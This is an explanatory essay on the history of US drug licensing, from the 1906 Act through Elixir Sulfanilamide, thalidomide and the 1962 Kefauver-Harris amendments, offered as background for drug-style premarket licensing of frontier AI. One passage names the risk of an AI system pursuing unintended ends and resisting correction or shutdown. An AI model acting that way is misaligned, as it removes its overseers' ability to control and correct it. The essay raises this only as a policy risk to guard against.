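# The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments and proposals for drug-style premarket licensing of AI

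## Drug control before 1962 and what premarket licensing means

The Kefauver-Harris amendments, a United States law passed in 1962, require a drug's maker to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The maker cannot sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines, approves it. Congress passed the amendments after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Since 2016, scholars, senators, AI executives and White House officials have proposed similar premarket approval for the most capable AI models.

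Premarket licensing forbids anyone to sell or release a product until a government body has approved it. American drug law began in 1906 with rules about labels, added a safety check in 1938, and only in 1962 required every new drug to get explicit approval before sale.

### The 1906 Act: labels and seizures

The *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* made it an offence to ship "adulterated" or "misbranded" drugs across U.S. state lines. A drug was adulterated if its strength or purity fell below the standard in the official reference books or the standard its maker claimed. A maker could depart from the official standard if the label plainly said so. A drug was misbranded if its label was false or misleading, or left out the amount of any of eleven listed substances, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine.

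The 1906 Act's controls took effect once a drug was on the market. Government chemists examined samples, and if they found a violation, a federal prosecutor could ask a court to seize the goods or fine the shipper, by at most $200 for a first offence. Makers needed no permission to start selling a drug and had no duty to test it. The law professor David Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, described the FDA of those years as a policing organisation "acting after the event". He had helped draft the bill that eventually replaced the 1906 Act, so he was hardly neutral, but the Act's text supports his description.

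The Act was weakest on the two things a patient would most want to know, one of which was whether the drug worked. In 1910 the government took the maker of "Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", a worthless product, to court over its label. The Supreme Court ruled for the maker in *United States v. Johnson* (1911), holding that "misbranded" covered false statements about a drug's contents but not about what it would cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which outlawed claims of cure that were "false and fraudulent". The word "fraudulent" meant that prosecutors had to prove the maker intended to deceive, so a vendor who sincerely believed in a useless remedy was safe. Cavers cites a former horse liniment whose label promised to cure tuberculosis; the government spent ten years and $75,000 getting that claim removed.

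The 1906 Act also did not ban harmful drugs as such. Cavers writes that the FDA could not stop the sale of even a lethal product that met its own standard of potency and carried an honest label. In 1934 the agency began to investigate diet preparations containing dinitrophenol, a chemical that raised the metabolic rate to dangerous levels and caused many deaths and injuries. The agency could not seize them, and the most it could do, according to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, was post warnings.

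### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

The year before, Senator Royal Copeland of New York had introduced a bill for a stronger law, which FDA officials and outside lawyers, including Cavers, had drafted. It contained no licensing system. Cavers thought licensing would "greatly augment consumer protection", but he was sure Congress would not have accepted it, and he doubted anyone yet knew how to solve the scientific and administrative problems it would raise. Even without licensing, the bill sat in Congress for five years while drug makers worked to weaken it, as did apple growers, who were worried about limits on pesticide residue, and publishers, who were worried about advertising revenue.

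A poisoning changed the bill. Sulfanilamide was a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported in June 1937 that customers in the southern states wanted the drug as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in September Massengill sent out 633 shipments of it under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. Nobody at the company had tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require them to. A few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have shown that it was toxic.

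The first reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October. By the time FDA inspectors arrived at Massengill's headquarters, the firm had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The agency insisted on a blunter message and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They recovered a little over 234 of the 240 gallons. Patients had drunk the rest. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. Cavers, writing a few months after the new law passed, counted at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90.

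Even the recovery of the drug depended on the name Massengill happened to choose. Strictly speaking, an "elixir" contains alcohol, and this one did not, so the FDA could charge misbranding. Had the company called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to seize it.

The AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, presents the history of American drug law as a series of public scandals, each followed by a statute. That is true of the section of the 1938 Act that required a check before sale, which was new and was a direct response to the elixir scandal. But most of the Act had been in draft since 1933. By Cavers's own account, those drafts might not have prevented the deaths, because they would have let the elixir reach the market and only made it easier to seize afterwards.

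Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in June 1938, the maker of a new drug had to file an application with the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, before selling it. The application had to contain full reports of the maker's investigations into the drug's safety, its ingredients and composition, a description of the manufacturing methods and controls, the proposed label, and samples on request. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing, and the maker could then sell the drug, unless the Secretary had refused the application or postponed the date to allow more study. The Secretary could postpone it to no later than 180 days after filing.

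The Secretary had to refuse an application, after offering the maker a hearing, on any of four grounds:

- The maker had not run adequate safety tests by all the methods that could reasonably apply.
- The tests showed the drug to be unsafe under the conditions on its label, or failed to show it to be safe.
- The factory's methods could not guarantee the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
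- The Secretary did not have enough information to tell whether the drug was safe.

A maker could appeal to a federal court, which had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if the evidence supported them.

The second and fourth grounds moved the burden of proof to the maker. Under the 1906 Act, the government had to show that a maker had broken the law. Under these grounds, a gap in the maker's evidence was enough to keep a drug off the market. Once the application took effect, however, doubt alone was not enough to suspend it. The Secretary had to find that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe, or that the maker had filed an untrue statement.

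The FDA's own history, *Part II*, says that the 1938 Act mandated "pre-market approval", which seems to overstate it slightly. A drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing for sixty days, and the agency received more than 1,200 applications in the first year alone. Copeland's first bill in response to the elixir, which the Senate passed in May 1938, was stricter. It would have barred a new drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe unless its maker held an official finding that it was "not unsafe for use". The text that became law, including the sixty-day rule, came from a House bill.

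The Act left a second loophole by telling the Secretary to exempt drugs intended only for research by qualified experts. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* recounts that, in practice, makers routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try the drugs on their patients. The 1938 application also concerned only safety, so a maker did not have to show that the drug worked.

### Approval regulation and the looser tools

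Proposals for "an FDA for AI" usually don't specify which of the FDA's many activities they would copy. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation, a form of premarket licensing with compulsory experiments. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The 1938 Act comes close to this for safety, with the large exception that it did not require the regulator to make a decision.

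Each part strengthens the other. Because a firm cannot sell without the regulator's consent, the regulator can set rules for the firm's tests and expect it to comply. The regulator also probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of such a regime comes from these tests and comparatively little from the agency's decision. They add that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it will soon submit another application and has good reason to keep the regulator's trust even when its current drugs are selling well.

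Firms' behavior after approval offers some evidence of how much the FDA's veto matters. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had made a total of 85 commitments to run further studies after approval. Five years later they had fulfilled 26. Some of the other studies may have needed more time, but companies seem unlikely to have moved so slowly on trials they had to complete before they could sell their drugs.

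Governments can control a product in several other ways that are easily confused with licensing. None of the methods below makes the sale of a drug depend on an official's judgement of test results.

**Registration** requires companies to identify themselves to the government. Since 1962, every drug manufacturer has had to give the FDA its name and the addresses of its plants each year. This information identifies whom the agency can inspect, but it doesn't show whether any particular drug is safe.

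**Disclosure** requires a firm to publish or report facts and leaves the decision to others. The clearest drug example is the 1906 list of eleven ingredients, which led many makers of patent medicines to remove narcotics from their products rather than print them on the label. The list did not protect people from the elixir, because it did not include the deadly solvent.

**Audit** means on-site inspection. The 1938 Act allowed officials to enter a drug factory and inspect its equipment, materials and labels, but only with the owner's permission. A stronger audit power would not require permission. Even then, an inspector who found a problem would need a separate power to stop the sale.

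**Liability** makes a firm pay for harm it has caused. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award to a musician who lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The threat of such awards can make firms more careful, but courts award damages only after somebody has been hurt, and the firm must still exist and be able to pay.

The Phenergan case also shows that these tools can operate together, since the FDA had approved the drug's label and the Court held that this did not shield the company from liability. Carpenter and Ezell note more generally that approval regulation usually exists alongside liability, inspection and other tools, so an argument for one is not by itself an argument against another. One of their AI examples is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025.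 It required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. This disclosure rule gave officials the kind of data a licensing body would want, but licensing would also have let them refuse a release.

### What a frontier model is

Most of these proposals would license frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models usually cost a great deal to develop, have abilities that people can use for harmful as well as useful ends, and pose risks to society beyond their individual users. A developer trains a frontier model on very large numbers of specialised chips, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text and other data well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Once a model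 is released, customers most often use it over the internet while the developer keeps the parameters. Some developers instead publish the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can run and alter. After release, developers and customers can fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, or build it into scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work through long tasks. Either can change what the model can do and how dangerous it is.

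Licensing AI is meant to prevent severe harms. A model could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or it could break into computer networks or help others do so. People could also lose control of an AI system, so that it pursues ends its developers did not intend and no one can correct it or shut it down any longer. The elixir poisoned only the people who drank it, and inspectors could collect the bottles from house to house. A model could harm people who never used it, and once its parameters are public, there is no realistic way to collect the copies.

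Anyone who wants to license AI models must first decide what the licence covers. A drug licence covers a molecule with a stated use, while an AI licence might cover a model, a modified version of it, or the training run that produces it. They must also decide what the developer has to prove, by what tests, and who judges the results. Finally, they must decide how much of each kind of error to accept. A regulator can let a harmful product through (a false approval) or keep out or delay a beneficial one (a false rejection), and a stricter standard of proof generally reduces false approvals but increases false rejections.

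## How thalidomide led to the 1962 law

The 1962 law addressed three weaknesses of the 1938 Act: automatic clearance after sixty days, the loose exemption for research, and the lack of any test of whether a drug worked. Estes Kefauver, the Democratic senator from Tennessee who began the effort, had mainly wanted to lower drug prices.

### Kefauver's inquiry into drug prices

Kefauver chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly. His staff started work on the drug industry early in 1959, and he held the first hearing on 7 December that year. The hearings filled twenty volumes. He restated the main findings in the Senate debate of 23 August 1962, which the Congressional Record (1962) prints in full.

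One of Kefauver's examples was the tranquilliser reserpine. The Swiss firm CIBA, which held the patent, offered the drug to the U.S. military at 52 cents per thousand tablets but charged American druggists $39.50. Another firm, McKesson & Robbins, made the tablets for 63 cents per thousand and sold them to druggists for $2.75. Kefauver blamed patents and brand names for the high prices. A patient whose doctor prescribed "Meticorten" had to pay nearly 30 cents a tablet, but if the doctor wrote "prednisone", the generic name of the same compound, the patient could shop around and perhaps pay 3 cents.

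Roman Hruska of Nebraska, a Republican on the subcommittee, answered that markups of this kind were based on manufacturing cost alone and left out research, selling and taxes. He said ten of the larger drug companies had made an average profit of 12.2% on sales between 1949 and 1958. Kefauver replied that other industries also paid for research and had nothing like these markups. Both men's figures could be right, since a company can charge many times what a pill costs to make and spend most of the difference on research and selling.

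The question of whether the drugs worked came up incidentally in the hearings. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann recounts that a former company executive complained to the subcommittee about dubious advertising, then added that, worse, some of the products did not work. The hearings also revealed that Henry Welch, who ran the FDA's antibiotics work, was drawing money from a medical magazine he half owned. Drug companies he was supposed to regulate paid the magazine for reprints of its articles. He resigned around the time of the hearings.

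Kefauver introduced his bill in April 1961. It would have required proof that a drug was effective, generic names and side effects in advertisements, and a federal licence for every drug manufacturer. Abraham Ribicoff, then the secretary of health, education and welfare, gave him a good debating point for the effectiveness rule by noting that since 1913 makers of hog drugs had faced a requirement that makers of human drugs never had, to prove that their products worked.

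The most contested sections concerned patents. A company that patented a new drug would have had exclusive rights to it for three years instead of the usual seventeen, and would then have had to license any qualified competitor for a limited royalty. Another section would have made it harder to patent slightly altered versions of existing drugs. A third would have exposed the private deals by which rival applicants settled who got a patent.

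Representatives of the American Medical Association testified that they could support nothing in the bill. By Kefauver's account, the drug manufacturers opposed every change at first but later accepted about three-quarters of the provisions. Swann describes the industry's opposition as strident and says that some of Kefauver's own party opposed him and that the White House did not support him early on. The subcommittee approved the bill five to three, along party lines. The full Judiciary Committee then removed all three patent sections. In April 1962 President Kennedy wrote to the committee's chairman, James Eastland of Mississippi, to urge early passage of the rest of the bill, but he accepted that compulsory licensing might need further study. The committee reported a bill without compulsory licensing on 19 July.

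### Thalidomide and the American application

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Its main attraction was that nobody seemed able to take a fatal overdose of it, whereas barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could kill. Doctors also found that it relieved morning sickness. The drug went on sale without any tests in pregnant women, and women in 46 countries took it while they were pregnant or shortly before.

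Thalidomide crosses the placenta, and in the early weeks of pregnancy it can stop a child's limbs from forming. Many affected children had phocomelia, a very rare condition in which the hands grow directly from the shoulders or the feet from the hips. Others had damaged eyes, ears or hearts. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, and about 40% of them died at or soon after birth.

Doctors took years to find the cause of the defects. In 1958 one former paediatrician in Bavaria blamed nuclear weapons tests. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, independently traced the defects to thalidomide. Grünenthal promptly took the drug off the German market, but Canadian pharmacies went on selling it into 1962.

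In the United States, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier. She was unusually well prepared to review it because she had helped investigate the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths as a graduate student in Chicago and, during the Second World War, had studied how drugs pass from mother to foetus.

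Kelsey had sixty days to stop Kevadon from clearing automatically. She thought the clinical evidence read more like testimonials than trials. She also wanted data on long-term toxicity, because people take sedatives for long periods. She returned the application as incomplete, and when Merrell sent more material, she again asked for what was missing. Each round delayed the automatic clearance. Merrell's representatives complained to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her colleagues backed her.

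Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, first objected to thalidomide for reasons unrelated to birth defects. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that some patients taking the drug had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful and sometimes lasting form of nerve damage. Merrell, which had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, had not told her. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and Merrell still had not supplied it when reports of birth defects came from Germany. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

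Merrell had meanwhile been giving thalidomide to American patients under the research exemption, which did not require Kelsey's consent. FDA officials assumed that this was an ordinary study with a few dozen doctors, but the company had supplied more than 1,000, who gave the tablets to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. Another FDA account, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, gives the number of doctors as 1,200.

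The FDA counts 17 American births with defects tied to thalidomide. In about seven cases the parents had brought the drug in from abroad, and in about ten it came from Merrell's "investigation". Jennifer Vanderbes argues in *Wonder Drug* (2023) that Merrell's distribution harmed many more children than the official count includes. Federal officials were mainly collecting evidence for a possible prosecution, so they did not try to trace every case, and 17 is best read as a minimum.

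### From a stalled bill to a unanimous vote

American newspapers were slow to pick up the story. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins, had seen the injured children in Europe, and in the spring of 1962 she described them to Kelsey and then to Congress. A few short reports followed. Kefauver's bill had stalled, and his staff, seeing that the story could help it, leaked Kelsey's role to *The Washington Post*. The paper ran the story on the front page in July, and within days it was news around the world.

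On 3 August Kennedy asked the Senate for tougher amendments. He also gave Kelsey a medal and warned the public at a press conference that thalidomide might still be in their medicine cabinets. The bill went back to the Judiciary Committee, which unanimously reported a stronger version on 21 August. Two days later, Kefauver and John Carroll of Colorado added a floor amendment that let the FDA require animal tests before a company tried a new drug on people.

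Kefauver also tried to restore part of his patent plan. He offered a milder form of compulsory licensing, which would have applied only if a company charged druggists more than five times its costs of production and research. A competitor could then have made the drug after three years, for a royalty of 8%. Eastland said that adopting it would be "a crime against humanity", because no company would pay for research it could not profit from. Sam Ervin of North Carolina objected that a company could escape the rule by pricing just under the limit. Even Carroll, one of Kefauver's closest allies, doubted that the amendment was constitutional. The Senate set it aside by 53 votes to 28. Kefauver then held back his remaining patent proposal, on disclosing settlements, in return for a promise of hearings.

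The proposed federal licence for manufacturers had also been dropped; Hruska told the Senate that the drug industry "is not a public utility". The main remaining measure to lower prices required labels and advertisements to print the generic name at least half as large as the brand name, in the hope that doctors would start using generic names. According to Time's *Medicine*, published the week after the signing, nobody could expect the law to lower the price of any drug.

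The Senate passed the bill on 23 August by 78 votes to none, and colleagues of the 22 absent senators announced that all of them would have voted for it. The House, where Oren Harris of Arkansas sponsored the legislation, approved the final text on 4 October by 347 to none, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. The FDA's account correctly describes the votes as unanimous, but its date of 2 October for passage by both houses does not match the roll call. Kennedy signed the law on 10 October.

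*Time* credited the shock over thalidomide rather than Kefauver's three years of work. Paul Douglas of Illinois similarly said that men who had fought Kefauver for years were now climbing on the bandwagon. Hruska instead said that he and others could vote for the bill because the provisions they objected to were gone. I think the two votes of 23 August support both explanations. Thalidomide helped turn a party-line bill into a unanimous one, but limits on patents still lost by 25 votes that same afternoon, despite national alarm about drugs.

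### Did the law answer the disaster?

The best-known part of the 1962 law requires makers to prove that their drugs are effective, but that rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which was by all accounts a good sedative. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA already had the power to judge safety, which Kelsey had used to keep the drug off the market. Hruska said during the debate that existing law had been "ample to detect and bar thalidomide". *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, a later study of the law's effects by the economist Henry Grabowski, has a foreword by another writer, who calls Congress's response to thalidomide "largely a non sequitur".

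I think this criticism is right about how people usually tell the story, but it gets the order of events wrong when applied to the senators who wrote the bill. Kefauver proposed the efficacy rule in 1961 because witnesses had told him about worthless products and misleading advertisements. Kennedy had already listed the effectiveness of drugs among the bill's aims in a letter of April 1962, three months before the *Post* article. Thalidomide supplied the votes for the rule, but the rule was written to deal with drugs that did not work and should be judged on the evidence about them.

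Hruska's claim that the old law was ample also overstates the law's strength. The 1938 Act kept thalidomide off the market because a reviewer, Kelsey, repeatedly found the application inadequate and objected before each deadline for more than a year. She was one of seven full-time doctors reviewing drugs for the whole country, with help from four part-timers. If she had been ill, less stubborn, or busy with another file when a deadline came, Merrell could have started selling the drug without anyone at the FDA having decided that it was safe. The 1962 law ended this automatic clearance.

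About ten of the 17 American cases resulted from the second gap, because the tablets came from doctors who handed them out under the research exemption, which the FDA barely supervised. Carroll told the Senate that thalidomide had been in clinical testing for two years without the knowledge of the FDA's parent department, and that another company, Smith, Kline & French, had tested it in 1956 and 1957 without the FDA's knowledge. The 1962 law gave the FDA power over the testing of new drugs on people. The foreword to Grabowski's book dismisses this power too, on the ground that experience had shown no need for it. That is hard to accept when more than half of the known American victims were the children of women in a company's unsupervised trial.

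Hruska's better argument on this point was that the FDA was already drafting stricter rules for trials under the old law. But the draft would have let a company begin tests on people as soon as it notified the agency, unless the FDA stepped in. The FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, had told a Senate hearing on 9 August that companies would have to wait about ten days. A week later he wrote to Hubert Humphrey, who had chaired the hearing, to say he had been mistaken. Humphrey pointed out that the FDA's silence would again count as consent, and that its files were in such poor order that it might not notice a problem in time. Carroll argued that a statute would put the rules on a firm legal footing.

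Kefauver thought the new powers would have prevented the ten cases. He told the Senate that tests on rabbits would have revealed the deformities, and a British pharmacologist did find them in rabbits once he knew what to look for. But somebody would have had to ask for tests on pregnant animals, and few people did before thalidomide. Tighter control would more certainly have limited the number of people exposed. An official who saw a plan to supply over 1,000 doctors with a sedative, supposedly for research, could have asked why the study needed so many doctors.

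Another, more general defence of the efficacy rule is that nobody can judge a drug's safety without knowing what good it does. Every drug harms someone. Nerve damage might be acceptable in a drug that cures cancer, but it is plainly unacceptable in a sleeping pill when other sleeping pills exist. Grabowski reports that FDA officials describe their decisions as weighing benefits against risks. Even before 1962, the agency had ruled in some cases that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective.

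I find this argument persuasive but limited. It shows that a regulator needs evidence of benefit to judge safety, particularly when a drug is dangerous. It doesn't show that the maker of a nearly harmless drug should have to prove efficacy to the same standard, or that the proof must come before sale. It also does little to connect the efficacy rule to thalidomide, which worked as a sedative but whose worst risk nobody had measured. Better proof that it worked would, if anything, have helped Merrell's application.

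The thalidomide disaster exposed the gaps in trials and clearance, while the efficacy rule was an older proposal that passed along with the measures to close them. The 1938 Act had come about in much the same way, with a safety check added late. Philip Hart of Michigan, who had sponsored the 1962 bill with Kefauver, cited the Triangle shirtwaist factory fire and a series of mining accidents as other cases in which Congress or the states acted only after people had died. Douglas ended the debate by asking whether mankind could "educate itself only by disaster and tragedy".

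A disaster seems to determine when a law passes and how large the majority is, but to affect its contents much less. Legislators in a hurry use the draft they have, add clauses aimed at the latest harm, and drop the ones that still have powerful opponents, which in 1962 meant the patent and price provisions that had started the inquiry. So one has to ask of each clause whether it would have prevented the harm and, if not, what other evidence supports it, since a clause unrelated to the disaster may still be sound. The same would apply to AI. If a serious accident with an AI model led Congress to pass a licensing law, much of the text would probably come from bills written earlier for other reasons.

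Disasters also draw more attention to the harm of allowing a dangerous drug than to the harm of delaying a useful one. Hruska reminded the Senate that the FDA fails the public when it withholds a useful medicine, just as it does when it lets a harmful one through, and Kenneth Keating of New York said that a cure for cancer should reach patients as soon as was safe. Neither had evidence as striking as the photographs of the thalidomide children, since patients who suffer because a drug arrives late generally don't know that it exists.

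## What the 1962 law requires, step by step

Kennedy signed the bill, titled the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, as Public Law 87-781. Its provisions on drug approval mostly insert words into the 1938 Act. For example, a company already had to report whether its drug was "safe for use", and the 1962 law added "whether such drug is effective in use". The law gave the new powers to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, whose department included the FDA, and the FDA uses nearly all of them on the Secretary's behalf.

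To see how the law's requirements fit together, suppose a company has made a new compound and wants to sell it as a tablet that relieves arthritis pain.

### Testing the tablet on people

The law forbids the company to ship the tablet across state lines until the FDA has approved it, yet the company needs results from patients to win approval. An exemption for research lets it run the trials. Merrell used the 1938 version of this exemption to hand out thalidomide. In 1962 Congress allowed the FDA to attach conditions to it:

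- The company first reports its laboratory and animal tests, which must be good enough to justify trying the drug on people.
- Each investigator, meaning an expert who runs a trial, signs an agreement to supervise the patients personally or through other investigators responsible to him. He also agrees not to pass the drug on to anyone else.
- The company keeps records of the results and reports them, so that the FDA can later judge the drug's safety and effectiveness.

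The FDA used this power in 1963. As the agency's historian Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a company must now file a package of documents, known as an IND ("investigational new drug"), before it first gives a drug to people. The package covers the animal results, chemistry, manufacturing process and plan for the first study. Under today's rules, the trial can still begin without the FDA's explicit approval if the agency doesn't object within thirty days of the filing.

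Wardell and Lasagna were critics of the 1962 law, but in *Regulation and Drug Development* they wrote that the IND and the FDA's guidelines on animal tests had largely ended the practice of giving people new drugs after "skimpy" testing. They were less happy with the tests for cancer and birth defects. In an ordinary toxicity test, researchers raise the dose until it does harm and then compare that dose with the useful one. They thought that many people wanted the cancer and birth-defect tests to prove that a drug carried no risk, which no test can do.

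The conditions on animal tests, supervision and records were optional, but Congress made a rule on consent compulsory. Senator Jacob Javits of New York sponsored it because so many people had taken thalidomide without knowing it was experimental. Investigators had to certify to the company that they would tell patients, or their representatives, that the drug was under investigation, and would obtain their consent. The rule also covered patients in the comparison group. An investigator could skip consent if he thought it "not feasible" or, in his professional judgement, contrary to the patient's best interests. Both exceptions left the decision to the investigator, who had an obvious interest in keeping patients in the trial. Junod notes that an independent review board must now approve a study's plan before it starts.

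Congress also made clear that investigators did not have to report directly to the government. They give their findings to the company, which passes them on. This was a known weak point, because Merrell had not told Kelsey about thalidomide's nerve damage. The law deals with it by making it an offence to leave out a required record or report.

The FDA's 1963 rules, rather than the law itself, divided the trials into three phases that are still in use. In Phase I, perhaps twenty to eighty people take the tablet, mainly so that researchers can learn its side effects at different doses. Phase II is the first controlled test of whether the tablet works. It involves at most a few hundred patients and may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a sign of inflammation in the blood. Phase III involves several hundred to several thousand patients, enough to weigh the benefits against the risks and to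 write instructions for doctors.

A trial is controlled if it compares patients who take the tablet with others who don't. Arthritis pain comes and goes, so without a comparison the company could not tell whether patients improved because of the tablet or just with time. Researchers usually assign patients to the groups at random, because doctors otherwise tend to pick their healthier patients for a new treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking the real tablet. These methods were fairly new in 1962. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published his famous randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948. In 1951, one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

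### The application and the 180 days

Once the trials are over, the company files its application. The FDA then has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the tablet or offer the company a hearing. The company has 30 days to accept the offer, and the hearing must begin within another 90 days. A company that accepts can therefore wait 300 days after filing for the hearing to begin.

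The FDA must refuse the application on any of six grounds. Four of these, on safety and manufacturing, come from the 1938 Act. Congress added the other two in 1962. Under these, the FDA must refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the tablet will do what its label claims, or if the label is false or misleading "in any particular". If none of the six grounds applies, the FDA must approve it. It cannot turn the tablet down because aspirin works just as well, because the price is too high or because doctors already have enough painkillers.

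Two changes from the 1938 Act matter more than the rest. The first is that silence no longer means permission. The 1962 law dropped the sixty-day default, so if the FDA misses its deadline, the tablet stays off the market. The law's appeal procedure doesn't help either, because it covers only orders that refuse or withdraw approval. A company could ask a court under general administrative law to make the agency decide, but the most it would normally win is a decision, which might be a refusal. An overworked agency used to let drugs through by accident, and now it holds them back by accident. (Congress later let the FDA charge applicants fees to pay for faster reviews.)

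The 1962 law also makes missing evidence count against the company on efficacy as well as safety. The company bears this burden of proof for as long as it sells the drug. Under the 1938 Act, the burden had applied only to safety, and only until the drug went on sale.

| Situation | 1938 Act | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| The agency takes no action by the deadline | The company may sell the drug | The company may not sell the drug |
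| The safety tests are inadequate | The agency must refuse, if it acts in time | The agency must refuse |
| The company has no good evidence that the drug works | This is not in itself a ground for refusal | The agency must refuse |
| New evidence puts the safety of a drug on sale in doubt | The agency must find the drug unsafe before it can suspend sales | The agency must withdraw approval if the drug is no longer shown to be safe |

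A company that loses has sixty days to appeal to a federal court of appeals, in its own region or in Washington. The FDA sends the court the record on which it based its order, and the court can uphold the order or set it aside. Only the applicant can use this procedure, not patients who think the FDA was wrong to refuse or approve a drug.

### After the tablet goes on sale

Once the tablet is approved, the company must keep records of what happens to patients who take it and report to the FDA as the agency's rules require. FDA officials may inspect and copy these records. They may also enter the factory and examine files, processes and controls, but not the company's finances or prices. Advertisements to doctors must summarise the tablet's side effects and effectiveness, but the FDA cannot demand to see an advertisement before it runs except in extraordinary circumstances.

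Suppose that a year later doctors begin to report liver damage. After offering a hearing, the FDA must withdraw its approval if it finds any of the following:

- Experience or tests show that the tablet is unsafe.
- New evidence, taken together with the old, means that the tablet is no longer shown to be safe.
- New information reveals a lack of substantial evidence that the tablet works.
- The application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

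The FDA may also choose to withdraw approval in some less serious cases, for example if the company repeatedly fails to file its reports or doesn't correct a misleading label within a reasonable time after a warning.

Because a hearing can take months, the law lets the Secretary suspend approval immediately if he finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. He cannot delegate this power, even to the head of the FDA. This makes a hasty or careless suspension less likely, but the experts who first see the danger have to persuade the Secretary, a political appointee, before sales can be stopped immediately.

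The law does less to produce new evidence about a drug after approval. It requires companies to report the information they receive and lets the FDA act on those reports, but it doesn't set out a programme of further trials. Companies have often been slow to finish the trials they promised.

### What "substantial evidence" means

In most of American law, "substantial evidence" is a low standard. A former FDA chief counsel placed it between a "scintilla" of evidence and a "preponderance". Junod reports that lawyers think Congress chose the term deliberately, since it could easily have required a preponderance or proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the 1962 law defines the term itself, with strict requirements for the type of evidence and fairly loose ones for how convincing it must be.

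The evidence must consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations". This wording came from a last-minute compromise. The drug industry apparently did not see how much it was conceding, but a government lawyer remarked that the wording "gives us all kinds of power". It ruled out most of what companies had been sending to the FDA. William Goodrich, the agency's chief counsel at the time of Kefauver's hearings, recalled that a company would leave samples with a doctor and get back a letter saying something like "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Congress defined neither "adequate" nor "well-controlled" and left the details to the FDA, although witnesses had told Congress that a good study needed at least a control group, random allocation and safeguards against bias.

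The definition adds "including clinical investigations", so some of the studies must involve patients. The company cannot win approval for the arthritis tablet on animal results alone, however well it reduces swelling in rats. The investigators must also be experts "qualified by scientific training and experience" to evaluate the drug's effectiveness, so letters of praise from family doctors would not be enough, no matter how many there were.

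The investigations are sufficient if such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from them that the drug works. Because the word is "could", the company doesn't have to convince every expert or, on a literal reading, even most of them. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, wrote that the evidence need not be "so strong as to convince everyone".

Finally, the experts' conclusion must concern the effect that the drug "purports or is represented to have" when patients take it as the label directs. The law therefore has no general test of whether a drug is effective. If the label claims that two tablets a day relieve joint pain in adults, the company must show that they do. It need not show that they slow the disease, help children or work better than aspirin, but it needs evidence for any of these that it also claims. The standard also covers uses that the label only "suggests".

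This approach lets a company make approval easier by claiming less, and a drug can pass with a benefit so small that few patients would notice it. The FDA has to decide whether the studies support a particular sentence on a label, which is a more definite question, and a much easier one, than whether a drug is good for society.

### The drugs already on sale

The definition remained largely abstract until the FDA had to apply it to thousands of existing products. Drugs that had cleared the 1938 safety check counted as approved under the 1962 law, and for two years the FDA could not withdraw them for lack of evidence that they worked. Some drugs that had never needed an application were fully exempt from the efficacy rule as long as their makers did not change the uses on the label.

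In 1966 the FDA asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the drugs cleared between 1938 and 1962. Thirty panels of experts carried out this Drug Efficacy Study. They rated more than 16,000 claims separately, each as "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" or "ineffective". They gave a fixed combination of drugs a different rating when they saw no substantial reason to think that every ingredient helped.

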